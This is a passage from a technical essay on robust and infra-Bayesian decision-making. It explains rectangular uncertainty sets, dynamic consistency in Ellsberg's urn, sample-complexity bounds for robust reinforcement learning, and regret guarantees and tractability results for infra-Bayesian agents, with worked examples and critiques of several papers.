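But rectangularity overstates the danger when the same unknown fact matters at several steps. Suppose a lot passes through two depots, exactly one of which has a faulty cooling unit, and passing through the faulty one causes a loss of 1. The agent doesn't know which depot is faulty, but the total loss is 1 either way. A rectangular adversary puts the fault at the first depot when the agent evaluates the first step and at the second depot when it evaluates the second, so the agent calculates a loss of 2. It would therefore accept a loss of 1.5 to avoid both depots, even though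 passing through them would cause a loss of only 1. With ten depots and one fault, it would calculate a loss of 10.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proposes one remedy, which is to limit how many states can have parameters that differ from their nominal values. In those states, the parameters can still take any value in their set. With a limit of one, the penalty for the two depots is again 1. One of the paper's two versions of the method remains tractable even when rewards and transition probabilities are both uncertain. But the designer has to choose the limit, which is easier with a known single fault than with errors of unknown origin.

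Rectangularity also discards everything the agent could learn and any links between actions. An example from Grand-Clément makes both losses easy to calculate. From the starting state, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. The second action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad one gives nothing, and both lead back to the start. Suppose p is either 0 or 1, so one of the actions always leads to the good state, and γ is 0.9.

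| How the adversary sets p | Highest return the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Once, before the first step | 4.29 |
| Anew at each visit, before the agent acts | 2.37 |
| Separately for each action | 0 |

If p never changes, the agent tosses a coin on its first visit, sees where the action leads, and chooses correctly on every later visit. If p can change at every visit, the agent learns nothing from the first result, and the best it can do is keep tossing the coin. If the adversary can use a different p for each action, it makes both actions lead to the bad state, so tossing a coin doesn't help.

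An s-rectangular model keeps the actions in one state linked, and its Bellman equation gives the 2.37. The more common (s,a)-rectangular model separates them and gives 0, even though one of the two actions is certain to work. Both models are rectangular, and rectangularity, as Blesch and Eisenhauer point out, excludes any learning about future ambiguity from past experience. In this example, that learning would be worth 1.92.

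### Plans that reverse when news arrives

Another argument for rectangularity is unrelated to computation. Without rectangularity, an agent that follows maxmin expected utility and updates each probability distribution separately can make a plan and then abandon it after learning something it foresaw it might learn.

Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, can produce the reversal. Before any draw, the agent prefers the bet on "black or yellow" (worst case 2/3) to the one on "red or yellow" (worst case 1/3). The agent then learns only that the ball drawn is not yellow. If x is the probability of black before the draw, Bayes's rule now gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + x). As x increases from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is now 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 0 for "black or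 yellow", so the agent wants to switch to "red or yellow".

| Worst-case chance of winning | Before the draw | After "not yellow" | Before the draw, with a rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | **1/3** | **1/3** |
| Black or yellow | **2/3** | 0 | 0 |

If the report had been "yellow", both bets would have won. So "red or yellow" is at least as good as the other bet after either report, yet the agent prefers the other bet before it hears one. With a prize of $100, an agent that foresees this change of mind would pay up to $33.33 not to hear the report. If it hears "not yellow" anyway, it will pay up to $33.33 to change bets.

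*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows when an agent that uses a set of probability distributions is dynamically consistent. Dynamic consistency requires that if two plans are the same up to now, and the agent will find one at least as good as the other whatever it learns next, it already finds that plan at least as good. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point in time is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates each distribution in its set by Bayes's rule and the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it includes every combination of probabilities for the next piece of news with probabilities that would apply after that news, even when these come from different members of the set.

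The credal set for the urn fails this test. The probability of yellow runs from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, but the two depend on each other. Red is certain after "not yellow" only if there are no black balls, and then there must be 60 yellow ones. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one allows every combination of these probabilities, including one in which all 90 balls are red. In that case "black or yellow" cannot win. The agent therefore prefers "red or yellow" from the start and has no reason to switch later.

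The agent achieves this consistency by giving up the one thing it knew about the urn, that 30 balls are red. It now turns down a bet with a known 2/3 chance of winning for one whose chance may be only 1/3, and it no longer chooses as Ellsberg's subjects did. As with the two depots, it mistakenly adds together two misfortunes that cannot both happen. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but they argue that anyone who drops it must explain how to resolve the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves.

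An agent could instead keep its original set and make the update depend on its plan. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) studies such rules, starting with two choices in a similar urn. In both, the agent is told that the ball is not yellow and then chooses between black and red. The choices differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid. To stay consistent in the urn above, the agent must choose red if yellow would have paid nothing and black if yellow would have paid the prize. It must therefore take account of a payoff it can no longer receive. The infra-Bayesian update also records such payoffs to keep the agent's choices consistent.

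Many people would find that odd. It violates consequentialism, which in decision theory is the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice. *Testing dynamic consistency and consequentialism under ambiguity* reports an experiment in which people made choices before and after a signal about a three-colour urn. Most of those who were averse to ambiguity kept to consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency. This describes how people behave, but it doesn't settle which principle a designer should give up. An agent that can bind itself to its first plan needs neither a rectangular set nor a special update, but it must then carry out a choice that looks wrong to it at the time.

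### How much data a robust policy needs

A robust agent usually has to estimate the nominal model, which is the centre of its uncertainty set, from data before it can guard against errors in that model. Sample complexity is the number of observed transitions the agent needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible. Most results assume the agent has a simulator of the nominal process and can draw a next state for any state and action.

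*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known bounds and proves new ones for KL sets. In the table, δ is the radius of the uncertainty set and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Set around the nominal model | Samples per state and action |
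|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Total variation | min(1/δ, 1/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| KL, δ below both (1 − γ)² and p_min | Same as ordinary learning |
| KL, δ at least log(1/p_min) | 1 / p_min |

With γ = 0.9, ordinary learning needs on the order of 1,000/ε² samples for each state and action, while robust learning with a total-variation radius of 0.5 needs only about 200/ε². A radius that large lets the adversary push the agent towards the worst state from any state, so the differences in value that the agent has to estimate are smaller.

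KL sets are harder because the adversary can make a rare transition much more likely, and rare transitions are hard to estimate. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent with 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of never having seen it. If the agent hasn't seen it, the failure has zero probability in its estimated model and therefore in every model in the KL set. Once δ reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can make any possible transition certain. The agent then only needs to know which transitions are possible, which is why ε does not appear in the last row.

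Between the two extremes, Wang and colleagues reduce the earlier upper bound, but their upper and lower bounds can still differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/p_min, whichever is larger. This factor is 100 if γ is 0.9 and p_min is 0.001.

All this assumes a discount factor below 1. If the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, there is no discounting to make the Bellman equation contract. In *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) construct a different measure of error that does shrink, and prove that the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², as it does with discounting. They assume that every policy's long-run average is the same from any starting state. The truck violates this assumption if failure is permanent, because under weekly servicing a truck that starts out working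 earns 0.45 a week for ever and one that starts out broken earns nothing. So the guarantee doesn't cover irreversible damage of this kind.

### Learning without a simulator

An agent that learns while acting can only sample the states it reaches. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, study an agent that learns in a single training environment over K episodes of H steps. In each episode, the agent estimates transition probabilities from the transitions it has counted, solves the robust Bellman equation with a bonus for rarely tried actions, and follows the resulting policy to collect more data. They measure robust regret, the total shortfall in worst-case value compared with the best robust policy.

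Regret provably grows no faster than √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK), ignoring logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, K episodes of H steps each, and sets of radius σ based on the χ² divergence (the average squared proportional change in probability). No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as K grows.

"Near-optimal" overstates their result for KL sets, because their bound on the number of samples includes a factor of exp(2H²) that the lower bound lacks. For episodes of ten steps, this factor is about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The bound shows that learning eventually succeeds, but it does not give a designer a useful estimate of how long that takes.

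The algorithm does much better in tests than this bound suggests. Ghosh and colleagues ran it on a gambling game with a biased coin and on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, and averaged the results over ten runs. It had lower robust regret than a standard non-robust learner and needed fewer episodes than competing methods to reach a given accuracy, with a larger advantage when episodes were longer. But they scored the policies against the same kind of set that the algorithm optimises for. The tests therefore show that it learns its stated objective efficiently, but not whether that objective protects against changes outside the set.

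In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), the same three researchers point out that transitions which are critical in the worst case may also be rare or absent during training. They extend online learning to problems too large for a table of states, with regret that depends on a measure of the value functions' complexity rather than on the number of states. Their guarantee requires that the worst case uses only transitions that can occur in training. Without that condition, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. The truck's agent could learn from a few mild failures how to prepare for frequent ones, but not for a kind of failure that the training environment never produces.

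### Adding robustness after training

Training against an adversary can make learning unstable, and the designer has to fix the size of the set beforehand. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained agent unchanged and make it more cautious when it acts. Their method needs an agent that has learned both a policy and a model of its environment. Before each action, the agent uses the model to simulate several courses of action. After each simulated step, the method shifts the predicted state a short distance in the direction that most reduces its estimated value. The agent then takes the action that does best in these pessimistic simulations.

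They tested it on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a jointed arm, using five separately trained agents for each. They changed the hopper's torso mass and its friction with the ground, and the arm's damping and gear ratio. In every case the pessimistic planner's performance fell less than the original policy's.

In further tests, the hopper's gain came mostly from the pessimism, while ordinary planning without an adversary accounted for a significant share of the arm's gain. The method also stops a simulation when several copies of the learned model make conflicting predictions about what happens next. Without this check, the planner did worse than the original policy in the arm test, apparently because it exploited errors in its model. A planner that guards against a changed world can therefore still fail if it relies on its model where it has no data.

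Herremans and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. The adversary minimises the value the agent learned in normal conditions, which matches the robust Bellman equation for one step but not over a longer simulation. Performance improved over a range of radii and fell when the radius was too large. They tuned the radius by hand until robustness stopped improving, which is hard for a designer who doesn't know what will change. Planning also takes time. One decision for the hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics processor. Those simulations ran for 20 steps, half the depth listed in the experiment settings.

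### What robustness costs a bus depot

The right amount of caution is partly an empirical question, and Blesch and Eisenhauer measured it on a well-known problem in economics. Each month, the manager of a bus depot either does basic maintenance on a bus or replaces its engine. Maintenance costs more as mileage rises, while replacement has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero. The manager doesn't know how far the buses will travel, but has 4,292 monthly mileage readings from 37 buses.

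They compare an "as-if" rule, which treats the estimated probabilities as true, with robust rules based on KL sets around the estimates. A confidence level ω sets the radius of each set:

radius = F⁻¹(ω) / (2N).

N is the number of observations for a given mileage, on average 55, and F⁻¹ converts the confidence level into a cutoff of the chi-squared distribution. At ω = 0 the rule is the as-if rule, and at ω = 1 the adversary may choose any distribution. In the data, monthly increases of more than 10,000 miles have a probability of 1.2%. The worst case at ω = 0.95 raises this probability to 2.5%, or to 3.2% with about half as many observations.

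The robust rule replaces bus engines later than the as-if rule does, even though one might expect a cautious manager to replace them sooner. At 75,000 miles, the as-if rule chooses basic maintenance with a probability of 25%, and the robust rule with ω = 0.95 does so with a probability of 43%. In one simulated history, the robust rule moved the first replacement from month 20 to month 24. If buses cover more miles than expected, a new engine also becomes expensive to maintain sooner, so replacing the old one gains less. Caution about a model therefore differs from ordinary caution, and a designer has to solve the problem to know its effect.

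When mileage followed the worst case for ω = 0.95, the as-if rule performed about 14% worse than predicted. This figure is not how much the manager would have gained by using a robust rule. For smaller errors in the probabilities, the as-if rule was the best choice. The rule with ω = 0.5 did better only once the actual probabilities were as bad as the worst case for an ω of about 0.2. For the rule with ω = 0.95, the threshold was an ω of about 0.5.

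Blesch and Eisenhauer then asked which ω a manager should choose before seeing any data. They covered the possible mileage distributions with a grid, drew 100 samples of 55 observations at each grid point, solved for the rules, and simulated their performance. The best ω depends on how the manager weighs the results across the grid.

| Criterion | Best confidence level ω |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-case performance | 0.36 |
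| Smallest largest regret | 0.1 |
| Highest average, all distributions equally likely | 0 |

Even a manager who cares only about the worst case should use a set of distributions much smaller than the usual 95% confidence region. A wide set protects against distributions that the data already make unlikely, and the manager does worse under all the others as a result.

These figures come from one problem, and Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs above their estimated values so that mileage would matter more. Their robust rules also assume rectangularity, although in the simulations a single unknown distribution governs every mileage level. The adversary can therefore combine errors that could not occur together, as it did with the two depots. A rule that kept the mileage levels linked might justify a larger ω, but it would be much harder to compute.

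## Learning when the truth is outside the hypothesis class

A robust planner guards against every model in a set its designer fixed beforehand, and if the set is rectangular, the agent can't use experience to narrow it. A Bayesian agent does learn, but if its class of models doesn't contain the truth, it becomes confident in a false model. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, is an attempt to learn from data using hypotheses that can be true without being complete.

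### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that no usable hypothesis of this kind is true of the real world. A true hypothesis would have to account for the agent itself and other agents, but an agent cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has.

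A wrong hypothesis class sometimes does little harm. Gelb considers an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at first. It estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate approaches 1/2, which misses the pattern but is reasonable. If the coin comes up heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run.

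An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set. For example, it might be the set of all distributions in which every second coin flip is fair, with no constraint on the other flips. The vaccine agent could have the hypothesis that each lot sent by the northern route has at most a 30% chance of spoiling. This hypothesis would be true even if the chance varied between 0 and 30% in ways that no fixed-rate model describes.

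The agent also has a prior over its hypotheses, and it takes the worst case only within each one:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ × ( min over p in Cᵢ of E_p[u(a)] ), summed over all hypotheses i.

Here wᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis i and Cᵢ is its credal set. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.8 to the 30% limit and 0.2 to a hypothesis with no limit.

| Act | Worst case with the 30% limit | Worst case with no limit | Score |
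|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 70 | 0 | **56** |
| Split | 58.5 | 20 | 50.8 |
| Replace | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The agent ships the vaccine, and would do so as long as the weight on the second hypothesis stayed below about 0.37. If it had put every spoilage rate from 0 to 1 into a single credal set, it would have replaced the vaccine.

Gelb's main example is a betting game against Omega, an imaginary being that is very good at predicting people's answers. Omega asks the player one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have yes or no as its correct answer. A correct answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may refuse to bet. A Bayesian player who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of the player's answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega asks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one. The player would get both questions right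 only a quarter of the time, and so loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian player makes no assumption about how Omega chooses the question, evaluates betting by its worst case, and refuses to bet.

A Bayesian who gave this trick some prior probability would also stop betting after enough losses, so the example is an argument against leaving out a hypothesis more than against Bayes's rule. The infra-Bayesian player has the advantage of not needing to think of the trick in advance.

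### An update that keeps to the plan

Epstein and Schneider enlarged the credal set to stop the agent from reversing its plans when it learned that the ball from Ellsberg's urn was not yellow. Infra-Bayesianism instead changes what the agent stores.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the method for problems with finitely many outcomes. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b). The first part is a probability distribution μ over complete histories, multiplied by a scale λ ≥ 0. The second part is an offset b ≥ 0. If f is the payoff of an act in each history, the affine measure gives the act the value

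λ × E_μ[f] + b.

The agent stores a set of affine measures and scores an act by the lowest value that any of them gives it. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. When the agent observes an event L, it replaces each pair by

(λμL, b + λ × E_μ[(1 − L) × f]).

In this formula, L equals 1 in histories where the event happens and 0 elsewhere. The first part keeps the probability of those histories under μ, without rescaling it to 1. The offset gains whatever the act would have earned in the histories the agent has just ruled out.

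The agent needs both the unscaled probabilities and the offset. Suppose the observation had a probability of 0.5 under one distribution and 0.01 under another. If the agent scaled both back up to 1, it would ignore that the observation was fifty times more likely under the first. If it left them unscaled but had no offset, the second distribution would nearly always be the worst case, because so little of its probability remained. The offset restores the value from the histories that made up the other 99% of the second distribution's probability.

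Both bets on Ellsberg's urn pay 1 if the ball is yellow. After the report "not yellow", the stored measures for three of the possible urns are as follows.

| Black balls in the urn | Scaled probability of red | Scaled probability of black | Offset | Value of "red or yellow" | Value of "black or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
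| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest value | | | | 1/3 | **2/3** |

The agent still prefers "black or yellow" by 2/3 to 1/3, as it did before the draw. It also still knows that 30 balls are red, which an agent with a rectangular set had to give up. If yellow had paid nothing, every offset would be zero and the agent would choose red over black.

A final step rescales the whole set so that a sure payoff of 0 scores 0 and a sure payoff of 1 scores 1. In this example the set already meets that condition. If the agent stores only one affine measure, the complete update is the same as Bayes's rule.

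The agent again gives up consequentialism to stay consistent, because it still cares what a yellow ball would have paid. Kosoy replies that the same objection applies to Bayes's rule, since a Bayesian's present beliefs also depend on an earlier, subjective prior. A learning algorithm has a particular reason to stay consistent, because its designer judges it by the performance expected at the start. Kosoy allows for exceptions, such as an agent with reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier.

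### Regret against a guarantee

An agent with such loose hypotheses cannot expect to discover the true process. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, therefore compare its earnings with what a true hypothesis guarantees. In each round the agent picks an action a, sees an observation, and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action. The environment may use any distribution in M(a), may switch to another one in the next round, and may react to everything the agent has done so far. M is true if the environment always stays within these sets. Its guaranteed value is

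V(M) = max over a of ( min over p in M(a) of E_p[r] ).

The agent's regret against M after T rounds is the largest value that

T × V(M) − (expected total reward)

can take in any environment for which M is true.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns, on average, at least about as much per round as the best of their guarantees. This would help the agent that settled on action B, which earned 0.6 per try, when it could have earned 0.8 from action A. It made that mistake because its model forced both actions to have the same success rate. Suppose it instead had hypotheses of the form "A earns at least q on average in every round, and B may do anything", and the same hypotheses with A and B swapped, for many values of q. The best true guarantee would be 0.8, so an agent with low regret would have to earn about that much, which is possible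 only by choosing A. The agent would not need to know how the two success rates are related.

An agent can also do poorly and still have no regret by this measure. Aryal and colleagues give the example of a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. If this is the agent's only hypothesis, its guaranteed value is 0.4, which it gets by always choosing arm 2. It then has no regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense, even if the probability stays at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2.

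Aryal and colleagues think the agent is right to ignore arm 1's good record, because an adversary might be making that arm look attractive. That follows if the agent knows only the two intervals. But if it also had the hypothesis "arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6", it could try arm 1 for a while and switch if the arm stopped paying. How much an infra-Bayesian agent can learn therefore depends on whether its class includes narrow hypotheses as well as wide ones.

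The more common standard for adversarial problems is the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because, for some robust Markov decision processes, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### How the learner reaches the guarantee

Appel and Kosoy's main theorem concerns an algorithm that turns predictions into decisions. In each round, an estimator predicts the results of every action. The algorithm then considers the hypotheses so close to these predictions that they can't yet be distinguished using the data. It randomises over actions to minimise the largest amount by which its expected reward could fall short of what any of these hypotheses guarantees. This minimum is the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), where ε sets how close to the predictions a hypothesis has to be. (Appel and Kosoy use a "fuzzy" version, which gives more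 distant hypotheses less weight instead of excluding them.) The algorithm also discards any hypothesis once the predictions' cumulative distance from it is too large.

The distance measures only how far a prediction falls outside M(a), so a prediction inside M(a) is at distance zero from M, however wide the set is. For example, a predicted spoilage rate of 10% does not conflict with the hypothesis "at most 30%".

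For every hypothesis in the class, the theorem gives the bound

regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

The number β bounds the total distance between the predictions and any true hypothesis, and α bounds the total amount by which the estimator overestimates rewards. Each bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm needs the value of T in advance, though a standard technique removes this requirement.

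In ordinary learning, limiting β would be enough, because accurate predictions cannot remain too optimistic. With credal sets, they can. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The predictions are too high in every round but never conflict with the hypothesis.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator controls both errors by imitating a betting market in which the odds are the predictions. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the odds fall outside the hypothesis's sets. Another bettor profits when the odds overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win more than that total, so neither error can continue indefinitely.

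For a finite class of N hypotheses with finitely many observations, this gives β ≤ ln(2N/δ), while α grows as √T. With δ = 0.0001, β is at most about 17 for a thousand hypotheses and 24 for a million. A large class therefore needs only a little more data than a small one, but may need far more computation.

If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if regret against each of its hypotheses grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. This holds if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and both α and β grow no faster than some power of T below 1. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The exact rate is less certain, because the upper and lower bounds on regret can differ. When dec(ε) shrinks as √ε, for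 instance, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as √T.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to robust Markov decision processes divided into episodes. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, regret grows as √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. The agent faces the adversary from the start and has to learn the uncertainty sets, unlike robust learners that train in a nominal environment.

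The bound does not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. A true hypothesis must hold in every round, whatever has happened before. If an early mistake permanently wrecks the refrigerated truck, then any hypothesis that guaranteed good results from driving the truck was false, and the bound based on it doesn't apply. Kosoy treats such traps as a separate problem.

### Which problems a computer can solve in reasonable time

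Appel and Kosoy's results concern how much data an agent needs, and they do not address how long it takes to compute each decision. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study that question for a simpler class, in which arms and outcomes are points in two balls of any dimension and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations,

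Cy + Bx + d = 0,

which the average outcome y of arm x must satisfy. Everything the equations do not fix is open to the adversary.

Such equations can link the losses at the two depots, exactly one of which has a faulty cooling unit. If y₁ and y₂ are the average losses at the first and second depot, the hypothesis is y₁ + y₂ = 1. The adversary decides how to divide the loss, but the agent counts a total loss of 1, where the rectangular planner counted 2.

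Kosoy and Pathak prove that an agent can learn this class with regret of about √T and computation that grows polynomially with the problem size and T. Under every hypothesis, each arm must have at least one possible average outcome, and the equations must cut through the ball of outcomes at a clear angle. If they barely touched its surface, a small error in the estimated equations could greatly change which outcomes seem possible.

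The agent keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. It picks the arm whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best, plays it for a block of rounds, and averages the results. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses an arm again. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a few enlargements are possible.

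With fixed-length blocks, regret grows as T^(2/3). The better algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty and ends a block as soon as the results conflict strongly enough with the current ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes. No algorithm can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, which are already known to have this limit.

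Small changes to the class make the problem much harder.

| Version of the problem | Computation |
|---|---|
| Arms and outcomes both fill balls | Polynomial |
| Outcomes fill a simplex instead | NP-hard |
| Arms fill a simplex instead | Polynomial |
| Arms fill a general polytope instead | NP-hard |
| Equations may contain products of arm and outcome | NP-hard |

The probabilities over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions), so the second row excludes many ordinary problems. The third row is easy because only the corners matter, so the agent has a short list of arms and can use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits.

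In the three hard cases, planning alone is NP-hard, so even an agent told the true hypothesis could not find the best arm quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. They leave open which other classes are tractable, and whether their techniques extend to the wider setting of Appel and Kosoy, which includes planning over many steps.

### Tests on small bandits

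Aryal and colleagues present their program as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. A computer cannot store an infinite set of affine measures, so the program stores only the corner points that can determine a worst case. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. Aryal and colleagues checked the agent by giving it a single affine measure and running it on four ordinary bandits, where its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

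In the bandit with the two intervals, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2. At worst it earns 0.3 less per round than it would have from arm 1. An agent that is certain arm 1 is better can earn 0.5 less than it would have from arm 2. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the intervals expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it also pulls arm 2. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, they compare their agent with agents that are certain of one corner of the range, and a Bayesian agent need not be certain.

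The trap bandits are more informative. One of the two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but leaves open whether the world is safe or risky. The two Bayesian agents have a prior over both. One is greedy, meaning it always takes the arm with the higher expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

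| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it had about a hundred times the regret of a Bayesian with the correct prior. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 regret on average and each needlessly cautious pull adds 0.4. If the runs were set up this way, the infra-Bayesian agent typically spent 99 of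 its 100 rounds in a safe world on the worse arm.

On the same figures, once an agent knows which arm gives more reward, caution has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian that started out considering the two kinds of world equally likely would therefore also have become cautious. The experiment shows an advantage over a Bayesian that was nearly certain of the wrong kind of world, but not over one with a moderate prior.

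It also doesn't test learning when the truth is outside the hypothesis class, because the Bayesian's hypotheses include both kinds of world. The Bayesian's only error is the weight it gives them. A better test would use an environment that no single distribution in the Bayesian's class describes, but that satisfies one of the infra-Bayesian's looser constraints.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. The agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The program chose the better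 policy at each level of accuracy. It was given the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

### When the credal sets are wrong too

Appel and Kosoy describe their realizability assumption as much weaker and more realistic than the usual one, but the theorem still gives no guarantee unless at least one hypothesis in the class is true. If lots sent by the northern route have a 40% chance of spoiling in a single hot week, the 30% limit is false, and the theorem no longer guarantees the 70 per lot based on that limit.

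The designer can protect the agent by including progressively looser hypotheses. A limit of 50% guarantees 50, because shipping is worth at least that much under it. A hypothesis with no limit can't be false, but it guarantees only the 40 that the agent gets by replacing everything. If the 30% limit fails but the 50% limit holds, an agent with low regret against every true hypothesis sees its guarantee fall from 70 to 50. Since β grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, adding them takes little extra data.

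Kosoy's more general reply is that the two kinds of agent make different assumptions. If all of a Bayesian's hypotheses are easy to compute, it is certain that the whole world is easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian agent only has to assume that the world has some simple, easily computed properties that it can exploit. This assumption is more plausible, but the properties may not be the useful ones. The vaccine agent's true hypotheses might all concern delivery times rather than potency, in which case its guarantee would be no better than if it had learned nothing.

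A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether the truth has to lie outside a Bayesian's class, because a learner can sometimes identify a process that it could never simulate. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and reports either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits a network in which every pair is linked, the first function reports the number of points and the second reports 1, so one query shows which function is hidden. Someone replied that the example works but that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that a class could be practical to specify, feasible to learn, and still contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent in the physical world, though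 a Bayesian class might well contain the truth for an agent in a small, closed system.

### Pessimism and the case for maximin

Another common objection is that worst cases will dominate every decision, since an agent can always imagine a disaster. Kosoy replies that the prior prevents this. The agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, and one of them may tightly limit the chance of a disaster. A hypothesis under which every act has the same result also doesn't affect the choice. If the vaccine agent gives a weight of 5% to a hypothesis under which a warehouse fire makes every act worth 0, the scores for shipping, splitting and replacing all fall by 5%, and their order stays the same.

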